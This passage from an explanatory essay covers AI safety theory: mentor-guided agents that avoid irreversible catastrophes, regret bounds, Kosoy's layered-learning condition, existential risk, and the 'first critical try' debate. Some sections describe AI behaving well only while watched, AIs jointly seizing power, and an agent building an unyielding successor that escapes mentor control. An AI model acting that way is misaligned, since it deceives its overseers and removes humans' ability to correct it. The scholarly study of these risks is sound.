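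Harms can also be hard to describe because they are delayed. Cohen noted in his summary of the 2020 agent that its safety theorem covers actions that cause an event immediately. Suppose the robot closes a valve and a pipe bursts a week later. "The robot takes an action that will eventually burst a pipe" is also an event, but a program that recognizes it has to predict what the plumbing will do, and may be too complex for the theorem to cover. The Golden Handcuffs agent has the same problem. A simple program can detect that the pipe has burst, but the agent yields to a mentor only then, after the damage has occurred.

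### Good surprises and bad ones

The theorem applies equally to harmless events. Suppose no mentor has ever delivered more than 100 packages in a day. "The robot sets down its 101st package of the day" is easy to describe, so with a large enough $L$ the optimizing policy will never do it before a mentor does. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't reach such an outcome if doing so takes more skill than the mentors have. Even reaching a particular time step can count as a new event. A short program can pick out step one billion, so if $L$ is large enough the agent hands that step to a mentor even though nothing unusual is happening.

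Cohen and Hutter give a small example of how their pessimistic agent can surpass its mentor. The mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually takes the better action more than half the time. They also argue informally that people often miss patterns in their surroundings that the evidence makes 99 percent certain, and that a 99 percent pessimistic agent could exploit these. This seems plausible for routine work, where an agent can improve on its mentor without doing anything strikingly new, but much less plausible for a task whose purpose is to achieve something unprecedented.

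### Whether the mentor stays safe

All these guarantees are only as good as the mentor. A mentor just needs to know something safe to do, which is easier than an overseer's job of recognizing every dangerous action and blocking it. A dangerous sequence of actions may be so complicated that no mentor would ever stumble on it, even if no mentor could explain why it is dangerous.

That may still be difficult, because a mentor takes over in a situation that the agent has helped to create. Kosoy's critic raised this problem using the example of the half-built reactor, and Ebtekar and Cohen list it as an open question. A mentor who is safe in a tidy warehouse may not be safe after the robot has spent a month rearranging it. The random turns make this harder, since a mentor may have to take over at any moment and keep control for hundreds of steps.

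The agent is also incomputable. The 2020 agent avoids this by considering only worlds that programs can simulate within set limits, but it is still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope designers can adapt neural networks instead, because some researchers think these networks succeed by approximating a universal prior. The theorems would not automatically carry over to such a system, because they depend on the agent giving enough weight to every short program for disaster, including programs that nothing in its training has suggested.

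Ebtekar and Cohen end their discussion with a problem that even the ideal agent would have. It chooses its actions as if it would never have to yield to a mentor, and it might build a successor that never does yield. A mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. If a short program could recognize when such a successor was being built, the safety theorem would rule out the agent building one before a mentor had. But the agent might build one just by writing and running ordinary-looking software, as its mentors may have done many times.

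## An agent judged by its total chance of catastrophe

The safety theorem for the Golden Handcuffs agent considers each harm separately and covers only harms that a short program can recognize. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell use a more direct measure, the agent's chance of getting through a whole run without a catastrophe. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, such as a crashed vehicle or a serious medical error.

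A run lasts $T$ steps. At each step the agent receives an input, such as a sensor reading, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Its payoff for the step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. Regret is the mentor's probability minus the agent's:

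$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $y_t$ is the agent's action, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $\mu_t$ is the payoff. If the mentor is perfectly safe, regret is the agent's total chance of catastrophe. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes its payoffs, because in practice people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

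### Why a vanishing average risk is not enough

Standard online learning adds payoffs instead of multiplying them, and theorists usually ask only that the average regret per step go to zero. Suppose the risk of catastrophe at step $t$ is $1/t$, starting from step 2. The average risk goes to zero, but the chance of surviving to step $T$ is

$$\tfrac12\times\tfrac23\times\tfrac34\times\dots\times\tfrac{T-1}{T}=\tfrac1T.$$

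After 1,000 steps, the average risk per step is about 0.65 percent, and the agent's chance of having survived is one in a thousand. After a million steps, the average has fallen to about 0.0013 percent, and the chance of survival is one in a million. So the average risk per step keeps falling while the total chance of catastrophe approaches 100 percent.

If the risk at step $t$ is $1/t^2$ instead, the chance of survival is $(T+1)/(2T)$, which tends to 1/2. The results differ because the $1/t^2$ risks have a finite sum, whereas the sum of the $1/t$ risks grows without limit.

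An even chance of disaster is still far too high for a surgical robot. Plaut, Zhu and Russell use a stricter criterion, which requires the expected regret over the whole run to go to zero as the horizon $T$ grows, even in the worst case. Expected regret can't go to zero within a single run, because the chance that a catastrophe has already happened never falls. Like Kosoy's delegating agent, their agent has to know $T$ in advance and be more careful when $T$ is larger. For example, an agent with a risk of $T^{-3/2}$ at every step has a total risk of at most $T^{-1/2}$, which is 1 percent for a run of 10,000 steps and 0.1 percent for a run of a million.

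### Borrowing answers from similar cases

An agent that asks about everything is as safe as its mentor but saves the mentor no work. To ask less often, it has to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. The assumption that lets it do this is local generalization: for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The left side is the difference in safety between doing what the mentor would do at $x$ and copying what the mentor would do at $x'$. The right side is a constant $L$ times the distance between the inputs.

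Suppose a controller reads the pressure in a boiler, on a scale from 0 to 1, and decides whether to open a valve. A wrong decision either way could wreck the plant. With $L=1$, copying what an experienced operator did at a pressure 0.001 away adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

Each mistake near a known case therefore adds little risk, but an agent can make many of them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that local generalization alone isn't enough to keep an agent safe if the number of questions it asks grows more slowly than $T$. In the worst case, its regret approaches 1, which means the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

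The proof uses a mentor whose behavior has no overall pattern. Suppose the pressure scale consists of 10,000 narrow bands, and in each band a separate coin toss decides whether the valve should be open or shut. The right action carries no risk, while the risk of the wrong one is zero at the edges of a band and 1 in 20,000 in the middle, the most that local generalization allows. The operator knows the right action in every band.

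A controller that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns the right action in at most 1,000 bands. Elsewhere it has to guess, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. These risks add up to about 11, so the plant's chance of surviving is roughly 1 in 77,000.

The proof needs enough bands that the controller can't ask about them all, but few enough that each mistake is serious. If there were only 500, the controller could ask about every one. If there were a million, even a controller that was wrong every time would have at least a 60 percent chance of survival, because each mistake would be so mild. When the agent asks at most $g$ questions, the proof uses about $\sqrt{gT}$ bands. As long as $g$ grows more slowly than $T$, this number is much larger than $g$ and much smaller than $T$ on long runs, and the total risk grows without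 limit.

### Mentors whose behavior has a pattern

Real operators don't toss coins for every narrow band of pressure. The positive theorem assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. There are two standard measures of simplicity.

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of answers. If the operator opens the valve above some cutoff pressure, the VC dimension is 1, because no cutoff policy opens the valve at one pressure and shuts it at a higher one. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner by choosing the inputs one at a time. It is infinite for cutoff policies, because the adversary can always pick a pressure between the highest at which the operator kept the valve shut and the lowest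 at which they opened it.

The theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension with "smoothed" inputs. With smoothed inputs, the adversary chooses only the distribution each input is drawn from, and can't make any region more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. At $\sigma=0.1$, a range that covers a thousandth of the pressure scale comes up at most 1 percent of the time, so the adversary can't keep placing inputs in the shrinking gap around the cutoff.

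A simple class is not enough without local generalization. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also consider a mentor who acts differently in just one of many bands, where a single wrong action makes catastrophe certain. An agent that asks about only a few bands will probably miss that one, and its regret again approaches 1. The simplicity of the class limits the number of mistakes the agent makes, but local generalization is needed to limit the harm from each.

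The algorithm combines the two:

1. The agent keeps a finite list of policies that approximates the class, with a weight on each. It draws one policy according to the weights and notes the action it recommends.
2. It looks through its recorded answers for the nearest input at which the mentor took that same action. If this input is further away than a set distance, the agent asks the mentor, copies the answer and records it.
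3. Otherwise, it takes the recommended action.
4. With a small probability at each step, it asks the mentor anyway and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.

The check in step 2 has to be about the same action. Suppose the policy recommends keeping the valve shut at a pressure of 0.8, and the controller has already asked about 0.7999. The earlier answer doesn't help if the operator opened the valve. But if the operator kept it shut, keeping it shut at 0.8 adds at most 0.0001 to the risk when $L=1$, even if the recommendation is wrong.

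If $n$ numbers describe each input, regret shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$, ignoring constants. The expected number of questions grows no faster than $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}\log T$, so the agent asks on a shrinking share of steps.

Unlike Mentee or the Golden Handcuffs agent, this agent doesn't need beliefs about every computable world, but it can still require an enormous amount of computation. For a class of Littlestone dimension 10 and a run of a million steps, the theorem allows the list to contain up to about $10^{54}$ policies.

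### A bound for a million decisions

For inputs described by a single number, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* gives a simpler algorithm whose bounds contain no unknown constants. The algorithm divides the range of inputs into buckets of length $1/g$, where the designers choose $g$. The agent asks the mentor once in each bucket and reuses the answer for later inputs in that bucket. After using a bucket for $T/g$ steps, it splits the bucket in half. The half containing the input it asked about keeps the answer, and the agent asks again the first time an input lands in the other half.

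If the mentor's policy changes action at most $K-1$ times along the scale, regret is at most $2LKT/g^2$. For inputs between 0 and 1, the agent asks at most $5g$ questions. A policy with a single cutoff has $K=2$. With $L=1$, $g=20{,}000$ and $T=1{,}000{,}000$ steps (nearly two years at one decision a minute), the controller's chance of catastrophe is at most 1 percentage point above the operator's, and the controller asks questions on at most 10 percent of steps.

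This guarantee covers a definite period and holds even if an adversary chooses every pressure. The infinite Littlestone dimension doesn't weaken it, because the adversary can force endless mistakes only by choosing pressures ever closer to the cutoff, where mistakes do almost no harm.

For a run of 10,000 steps, the same calculation allows a question at every step, so the bound is no better than constant supervision. For a run of 100 million steps, it allows questions on at most 1 percent of steps. To rely on the 1 percent bound on extra risk, the designers also have to know that $L$ is no larger than 1. The algorithm can run without a value for $L$, but if $L$ is really 50, that bound rises to 50 percent.

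### When actions change what happens next

Opening the valve changes the later pressures, but the regret defined above compares agent and mentor only on the inputs that the agent actually receives. If the controller lets the pressure drift to a level where even the operator would probably lose the boiler, the drift itself doesn't add to the regret. Asymptotic optimality has a similar gap, although the regret does count a catastrophe that the agent causes.

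Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, closed this gap by starting the agent and the mentor in the same state, running them separately for $T$ steps, and comparing their expected total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$.

The agent has to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, but this requires no new algorithm. Because the agent never observes payoffs, it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe, and its bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The proof uses payoff functions that track the chance of moving into particular sets of states. If the agent's summed payoffs fall short of the mentor's by at most $\delta$ in every such case, the agent is at most $\delta$ less likely than the mentor to be in any given set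 of states at any step. Being in worse states therefore adds at most $\delta$ to regret per step. Taking worse actions in those states adds at most another $\delta$ over the whole run, provided local generalization also holds for rewards. Total regret over $T$ steps is therefore at most $(T+1)\delta$.

For this to work, the mentor's actions must also have similar effects in similar states. If the agent copies an action from a nearby state, the probabilities of the next state may differ between the two states by at most $L$ times the distance between them.

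Up to logarithmic and constant factors, lost reward and the number of questions both grow no faster than $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For $n=1$ the exponent is 3/4, the same as in Kosoy's result for a merely sane advisor. Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible policy even if its advisor is mediocre, while this one is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as its mentor. But it can handle infinitely many states, so it never has to see the same state twice.

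The reward bound alone would not ensure safety. With $n=1$ and a million steps, the bound is about 32,000 rewards in the simplest case, so an agent could be certain to destroy itself in the last 32,000 steps and still satisfy it. The same algorithm also meets the bound on total risk, which rules this out.

### How the bound weakens as inputs get richer

For a class with a finite Littlestone dimension $d$, Plaut and colleagues bound the total extra risk by $LdT^{-1/(2n+2)}$ in their intermediate results. The table assumes the easiest case, with $L=d=1$ and a perfectly safe mentor.

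| Numbers that describe a state | Risk bound, million steps | Risk bound, billion steps | Risk bound, trillion steps | Steps for a 1 percent bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.56% | 0.1% | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% | 1% | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 32% | 18% | 10% | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 53% | 39% | 28% | $10^{44}$ |

In this case, the percentages are also the smallest average share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor. If a state takes ten numbers to describe, the mentor would still answer on more than a quarter of the steps in a trillion-step run. If it takes a thousand, as even a tiny image does, the bound falls to 50 percent only for a run of about $10^{603}$ steps.

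The bounds are for the worst case, so the agent may do better. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when $n$ is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect earlier data to help considerably, because their agent now has to cover the whole space by asking questions.

The agent also has to measure distances between states perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, something nobody has. Their example is a pair of X-rays, one with a 3 mm spot and the other with a 3.1 mm spot, which probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, local generalization could fail for a measure based on size alone, and a better measure would have to place the two images far apart.

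That reply preserves the theorem but makes the assumption harder to check. Whether two situations are similar in the required sense depends on whether the same action is safe in both, which the agent doesn't know when it enters a new situation. Plaut and colleagues say that the agent starts with no prior knowledge, but the designers still have to supply a measure of similarity that accounts for dangers nobody has met yet. Supplying that measure is easier than writing a prior over all possible worlds, but it serves part of the same purpose.

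### What is still asymptotic

The limit still compares agents built for different horizons, so no single agent gets safer the longer it runs. In the one-dimensional case, the agent built for a million steps treats a state as familiar if it is within 0.001 of a recorded one, while the agent built for 100 million steps uses a threshold of 0.0001.

Plaut and colleagues note that standard doubling tricks remove the need to know the horizon. The agent runs for one step, then restarts for two, then four, and so on. This works for average regret, but it can't make the total chance of catastrophe go to zero, because later caution doesn't undo the risk from the early runs.

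Designers could instead start the sequence at a long horizon. In the easiest one-dimensional case, the bounds for all the runs add up to about $6.3\,T_0^{-1/4}$, where $T_0$ is the length of the first run. If $T_0$ is a trillion, the total is about 0.6 percent, even if the agent operates forever. The agent then has to ask many more questions at the beginning. Some risk remains, but someone deciding whether to switch the agent on needs a limit on that risk more than a guarantee about ever longer horizons.

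The guarantee is also relative to the mentor. An operator with a one in a million chance of wrecking the plant at each decision has only a 37 percent chance of getting through a million decisions. A controller whose regret is 1 percent may have a 36 percent chance. If the mentor is eventually certain to cause a catastrophe, regret trivially goes to zero. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where no such person exists it may be better to avoid the application. The advice is sensible, but people can follow it only if they can tell how safe the mentor is, and a record without accidents is weak evidence about very small risks.

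### Doing without a mentor

Someone who has survived a bad case of food poisoning may handle food more carefully afterwards. Plaut and colleagues suggest that agents without a mentor might learn caution in a similar way, though their model doesn't cover this. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing.

At each step, the agent can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit, which means following a policy that works well in familiar situations. Committing can bring a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit. Rewards change with the input at a rate of at most $L$, and the agent knows one input at which committing is beneficial. The distance from this input measures how unfamiliar a situation is. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have brought.

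The first negative result is about agents that start by trying everything once, as standard bandit algorithms do. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, then for some rewards a single careless trial has an infinite expected loss.

Caution has limits too. Suppose that $L=1$, a run lasts 1,000 steps and every input lies at a distance of 1,000. Committing always brings a reward of 1 in one possible world and a loss of 999 in another. An agent that ever commits may lose 999 at once, while one that never commits may miss 1,000 rewards. The problem remains when the run and the distance grow together, so no agent can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero. This is the two-button panel with the safe option of pressing neither button, and an agent that takes that option still misses the reward if the good button was available.

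When the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut find an algorithm whose average regret goes to zero. It commits only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and stops committing wherever the evidence shows that committing does harm. But this guarantee is again about average regret rather than the total chance of catastrophe, and the trusted region grows with the horizon. With a longer horizon, this algorithm accepts larger single losses because it has more time to make up for them, whereas a mentored agent accepts less risk from each mistake.

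## Humanity facing catastrophes it cannot repeat

Humanity as a whole has never had a mentor. People have still tried many things without knowing what would happen, and so far none of them has killed everyone. An agent that keeps exploring a world full of traps would be unlikely to survive this long, so anyone who treats civilization as a learner has to explain why humanity has. The explanation also affects how far we can rely on past survival when judging new dangers.

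### A world where small groups could not ruin everyone

In the 2018 exchange that produced the two-button puzzle, Kosoy suggested that humanity has lived in a favourable environment. One person or a small group could hardly do anything that ruined everyone, and large numbers of people rarely agree to try the same unusual thing at once. So most mistakes harmed only some people, and the rest could learn from them. Kosoy compared history very roughly to episodic learning, with each human life as an episode. She added, speculatively, that this explanation isn't encouraging about our chances of surviving advanced AI.

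She also asked why, in billions of years, evolution never produced a gene sequence that destroyed all life on Earth. The only answer she could find was that it's hard to cause a lot of destruction. The critic replied that most species have gone extinct, and that the death of 99 percent of humans would be unacceptable even if the survivors could rebuild. The survival of life in general is a much lower standard than the one people care about.

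The critic did agree that some features of the universe make many traps avoidable. Physical laws are the same everywhere, so people can use in one place what they learned in another. Most effects of a local action stay local and fade. Small things often resemble large ones, so people can learn something about a nation by studying a city. Kosoy thought several of these features amounted to humanity being able to reverse what it does, provided that nobody applies too much "optimization power". She meant, roughly, that behaviour must not depart too far from some baseline.

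That proviso is a serious limitation, because technology lets small groups do things that were once impossible. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons require materials that are very hard to produce, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from common materials. He attributes our escape to luck, because physicists didn't choose to make nuclear weapons difficult to build.

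Suppose every group able to ruin everyone has a one in 100,000 chance of doing so in a given year. With ten such groups, the yearly risk is about 0.01 percent, but with a million, ruin within the year is almost certain. Kosoy's explanation works only while there are very few such groups.

### Learning one layer at a time

Kosoy also proposed a condition that allows traps as long as people learn enough before they reach them. She describes evolution, humanity, and individuals or small groups as a sequence of learners, perhaps followed by advanced AI. Each one inherits what the previous one learned and has a stronger effect on the world.

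The first learner must have only a small chance $\epsilon_0$ of entering a trap at each step, and it runs for $T_0$ steps with $\epsilon_0T_0\ll1$, so its total risk is also small. The second learner takes over with the first one's observations and, given these, must have only a small chance $\epsilon_1$ of entering a trap at each step. The same goes for every later learner. Each new layer of reality must therefore be safe to explore for someone who has studied the layers before it.

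For example, the first learner might run for 100,000 steps with a one in ten million chance of entering a trap at each step, the second for 1,000 steps at one in 100,000, and the third for ten steps at one in 1,000. Each stage then has a total risk of about 1 percent, although the third learner is 10,000 times as dangerous per step as the first. If the third learner ran for 1,000 steps at the same risk per step, it would have a 63 percent chance of entering a trap.

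Kosoy allows the sequence of stages to be infinite. The risks of all the stages must then add up to a small total, as must an agent's risks at each step, so a constant 1 percent risk per stage would be too much.

The condition may also be weaker than it seems. Kosoy pointed out that any learnable class of environments trivially satisfies a version of it, since the successful learning algorithm can itself serve as the safe first learner. She suggested limiting how much computation the first learner may use. She also wasn't sure that "we will know enough about each danger by the time we face it" adds anything to the assumption that the world is learnable. The critic found the approach interesting but didn't expect our world to meet the condition, and objected to treating an algorithm as safe to run in our world just because it works in worlds that meet it.

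### Dangers that people avoided by thinking

The critic mainly objected that people avoid traps by thinking as well as by learning from experience. One example was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Dealing with them took scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime. The other example was nuclear war, which rival states have avoided partly because each knows the other could destroy it in return.

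Kosoy replied that her picture allowed for this, because each generation uses what earlier generations learned. The critic thought this stretched the comparison with episodic learning too far, because if human lives were episodes for a learning algorithm, people would be born with the relevant knowledge. Instead, they get it from records, models and communication across generations. Kosoy considered this too literal, since by "reinforcement learning" she meant anything that performs well under uncertainty about its environment, including Bayesian reasoning.

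She also doubted that CFCs were a good test, because no small group could have used them to destroy humanity and, as far as she knew, people acted only after some damage was apparent. The history partly supports both sides. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted the damage to the ozone layer in 1974, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. But governments did not agree on international production limits until 1987, two years after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. Scientists used theory to identify the danger in advance, but visible and survivable damage probably helped to persuade governments. If a danger gave no such warning, governments would have to act on theory alone.

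Nuclear war is a better example for the critic, since nobody can test theories of deterrence or nuclear winter by starting several wars and comparing the results. Kosoy answered that she had meant the opposite, because earlier layers have already taught people that nuclear war is a bad idea, so exploring the present layer doesn't involve trying it. Her answer makes the two positions quite similar, because both now rely on people drawing the right conclusion about something they haven't tried. Kosoy and the critic still disagreed about whether an agent could be this careful and also have a guarantee of near-optimal performance in each possible world.

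### A 5 percent chance that nuclear war is good

The critic tested this with an agent that gives a weight of 5 percent to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be good, for example because it would eliminate other destructive technologies for a long time. Thompson sampling, which acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time, would start a war with a probability of 5 percent in each learning period. If peace provides no evidence either way, the chance of a war within $n$ periods is

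$$1-0.95^n,$$

which is 51 percent after 14 periods and 92 percent after 50.

An agent that weighed the two hypotheses against each other would not take this gamble. Suppose that if war is bad, peace has a value of 1 and war a value of 0, and that if war is good, peace has a value of 0.5 and war a value of 1. With the critic's weights of 95 percent on war being bad and 5 percent on war being good, the expected value is 0.975 for peace and 0.05 for war. The sampler starts a war whenever it draws the hypothesis that war is good, because it then ignores the 95 percent weight on the other hypothesis.

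Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably discard the pro-war hypothesis first, or at least greatly reduce its weight. The agent's initial policy favours peace, because that is best under the more likely hypothesis, and this policy loses much more value if war is good. She suggested that one might formalize this as a search for a fixed point. The optimistic prior she sketched in the same exchange has that form. Leaving out small random deviations, it gives each world $\mu$ the weight

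$$\xi(\mu)\propto\xi_0(\mu)\,e^{-\beta\,\mathrm{Regret}_\mu(\pi_\xi)},$$

where $\xi_0$ is the original prior, $\pi_\xi$ is the best policy under the new weights, and $\beta$ sets the degree of optimism. The agent thus gives less weight to worlds in which its own policy does badly.

With $\beta=10$, a peaceful agent has no regret if war is bad and a regret of 0.5 if war is good. The weight on "war is good" therefore falls from 5 percent to about 0.035 percent. Even a Thompson sampler using this weight would have only a 0.5 percent chance of starting a war within 14 periods.

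However, the equation has a second solution. If the agent's policy is to start a war, its regret is 1 if war is bad and 0 if war is good. The weight on "war is bad" then falls from 95 percent to less than 0.1 percent, and with these weights, starting a war is the best policy. Kosoy's argument reaches the peaceful solution because it begins with a peaceful policy, and that policy is peaceful only because the original prior already put most of its weight on "war is bad". The method can suppress a dangerous hypothesis that has little prior weight, but it would also strengthen one that has most of the weight. The agent therefore still needs a good prior, as the critic said.

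### Colliders, bombs and the evidence of survival

Kosoy's case for optimism relied partly on the example of early experimenters with electricity and chemistry. As far as she knew, nobody seriously worried about a physics experiment until the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which began operating in 2000. The possible exception was the Manhattan Project, when Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off nuclear fusion throughout the atmosphere. Kosoy noted that people raised these concerns only because they already knew enough physics to identify specific dangers.

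That knowledge also helped them look for answers. Physicists who assessed RHIC could point out that cosmic rays had been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Those collisions were similar to the planned experiments, so they provided the kind of evidence that Kosoy's layered condition requires. People who know too little to name a danger can't look for such evidence, so the early experimenters' calm doesn't show that they were safe.

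Careful reasoning can also be wrong. Teller's colleagues correctly calculated that the atmosphere would not ignite. But in *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes the 1954 American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, whose designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The fallout caused deaths and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord notes that the physicists got one of these two calculations right and the other wrong. He concludes that such calculations weren't reliable enough to stake humanity's future on, not that the atmosphere had an even chance of igniting.

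Bostrom argued in a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, that trial and error can't work for dangers that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. People usually see what goes wrong, limit the damage and do better next time. An existential catastrophe would leave no chance to do better, so people have to foresee the danger and pay for prevention before they have any experience of it. Ord adds that our institutions and habits are poorly suited to existential risks because they developed by dealing with smaller ones.

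Humanity's survival so far may be weak evidence that it handles extinction risks well, because every civilization that can examine its own record has survived. Suppose 1,000 civilizations each face a 50 percent risk of extinction per century. After five centuries, about 31 are left, all with the same record of survival as civilizations that never faced any risk. An equally large group that faced no risk would have more survivors, but philosophers disagree about how much that difference should reassure someone who finds themselves alive.

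A short record would be weak evidence even without this problem. The world has had rival nuclear powers for 77 years without a nuclear war between them. If the risk were 1 percent a year, the chance of going 77 years without such a war would still be 46 percent.

Humanity's record against natural dangers is much longer. Ord and two colleagues calculated in 2019 that, given some 200,000 years of survival, the risk of natural extinction is almost certainly below one in 14,000 per year. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in 10,000 from natural causes and about one in six from all causes, though he presents the second number as a rough personal judgment. The difference fits Kosoy's hypothesis well, since the long record is evidence about the forgiving environment of the past, not about dangers people have recently created.

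### Does advanced AI allow only one attempt?

The strongest disagreement about unrepeatable catastrophes concerns AI that is much more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, published a list of reasons for pessimism in 2022. In the revised version, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate an AI that would kill everyone if misaligned. Alignment here means that an AI's goals are compatible with human survival.

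Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a lot from weaker systems, whose failures they would survive, but he worries that those lessons may not hold for stronger ones. A system might behave well only because it understands that its operators are watching and that it isn't yet strong enough to defy them. He guesses that about half of all alignment problems would first appear after this kind of deception had become possible. He would accept a powerful and useful AI if it had a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

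Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, which explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. In a review titled *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) judged that the book's case isn't settled.

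Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agrees that there is only one critical try but argues that people can learn about alignment from earlier failures. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures and study deception before it becomes fatal. He also expects developers to keep training systems as their intelligence gradually increases, so no single training method has to keep working through a sudden jump. He thinks the difficulty is more institutional than scientific, because companies can sell valuable AI products without solving alignment and nothing forces them to solve it before it's too late.

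Gradual progress doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's argument. In the discussion of *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), a defender of the book contrasted a period when people can observe their failures with a later one when "failure kills the observer". Even if the change is gradual, lessons from the first period still have to apply in the second. But gradual progress can make the two periods more alike, so Christiano's point is still relevant to how likely the lessons are to carry over.

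Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, explains why having a single try need not be alarming. If a new bottle of water were poisoned, anyone who drank from it could die without a chance to learn from the mistake, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries about it. People also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising in conditions that were similar enough and less dangerous. The troubling claim about AI is therefore that safe experiments won't be similar enough to the dangerous case.

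Carlsmith also thinks that people may be able to avoid some critical tries. They could try to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could ever take over. But this would probably require other powerful AIs, which might be able to take over by working together. Even without cooperating, many AIs might leave people powerless if they all seized power within a short time.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject more of Yudkowsky's view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organizations change slowly. They argue that a system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones, and that a system without common sense would fail those earlier tests. This is a good reply to stories about a powerful AI that destroys the world by taking an instruction too literally, but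 a weaker one to concerns about an AI that behaves well only when the stakes are low.

Yudkowsky (2026) returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He points out that lending someone ten dollars cannot show whether they are fit to manage a billion, since an intelligent thief would wait for the larger sum. Most of his examples, though, come from engineering and war.

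NASA's Viking 1 lander could receive software updates by radio, so engineers could correct problems after launch. In 1982, an update intended to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. This cut off the radio link engineers needed to fix the mistake, and NASA never regained contact. Mars Observer failed in 1993 even though NASA had drawn on experience from earlier probes and well-understood physics. Fuel and oxidizer had probably leaked into the same lines during eleven months of weightless flight, which tests on Earth couldn't fully reproduce. Yudkowsky concludes that a statistical guarantee doesn't help when the conditions of use differ from the conditions of testing.

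His third example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. France could survive losing some of the many small battles it fought in 1940, but it could not start the war again with better defences after the Germans came through the Ardennes forest. Similarly, developers may get many chances to correct small errors in AI systems, but humanity has only one chance to avoid losing control of them altogether.

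These examples show what an unrepeatable project is, but they don't show how often such projects fail, because Yudkowsky chose them for their failures. Viking 1 had landed and worked for six years before the faulty update. Yudkowsky would reply that NASA understood its probes far better than anyone understands the inner workings of current AI. That seems to be his best argument, but it concerns present knowledge, which could improve.

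A reader replied to Yudkowsky that the disagreement has to be quantitative, since both sides accept that there is a critical try and that earlier experiments teach something. In the discussion under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, another commenter compared the situation to one where someone asks whether they will sell enough paintings to pay the rent. Reminding them that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer their question.

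Suppose ten serious problems will appear only in systems that are already dangerous, and that a failure on any one of them is fatal. If earlier research gives developers an independent 99 percent chance of handling each problem, they have a 90 percent chance of handling all ten. At 90 percent each, their overall chance is 35 percent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and experiments on weaker systems can't measure them directly.

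### What waiting is worth

If people can learn more before they take an irreversible step, it may be worth waiting even when the step looks good on average. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in a 1974 paper on developing natural areas, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. A society that preserves a valley can still flood it for a dam later, but it can't undo the flooding. Preservation therefore has extra value if better information is coming, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

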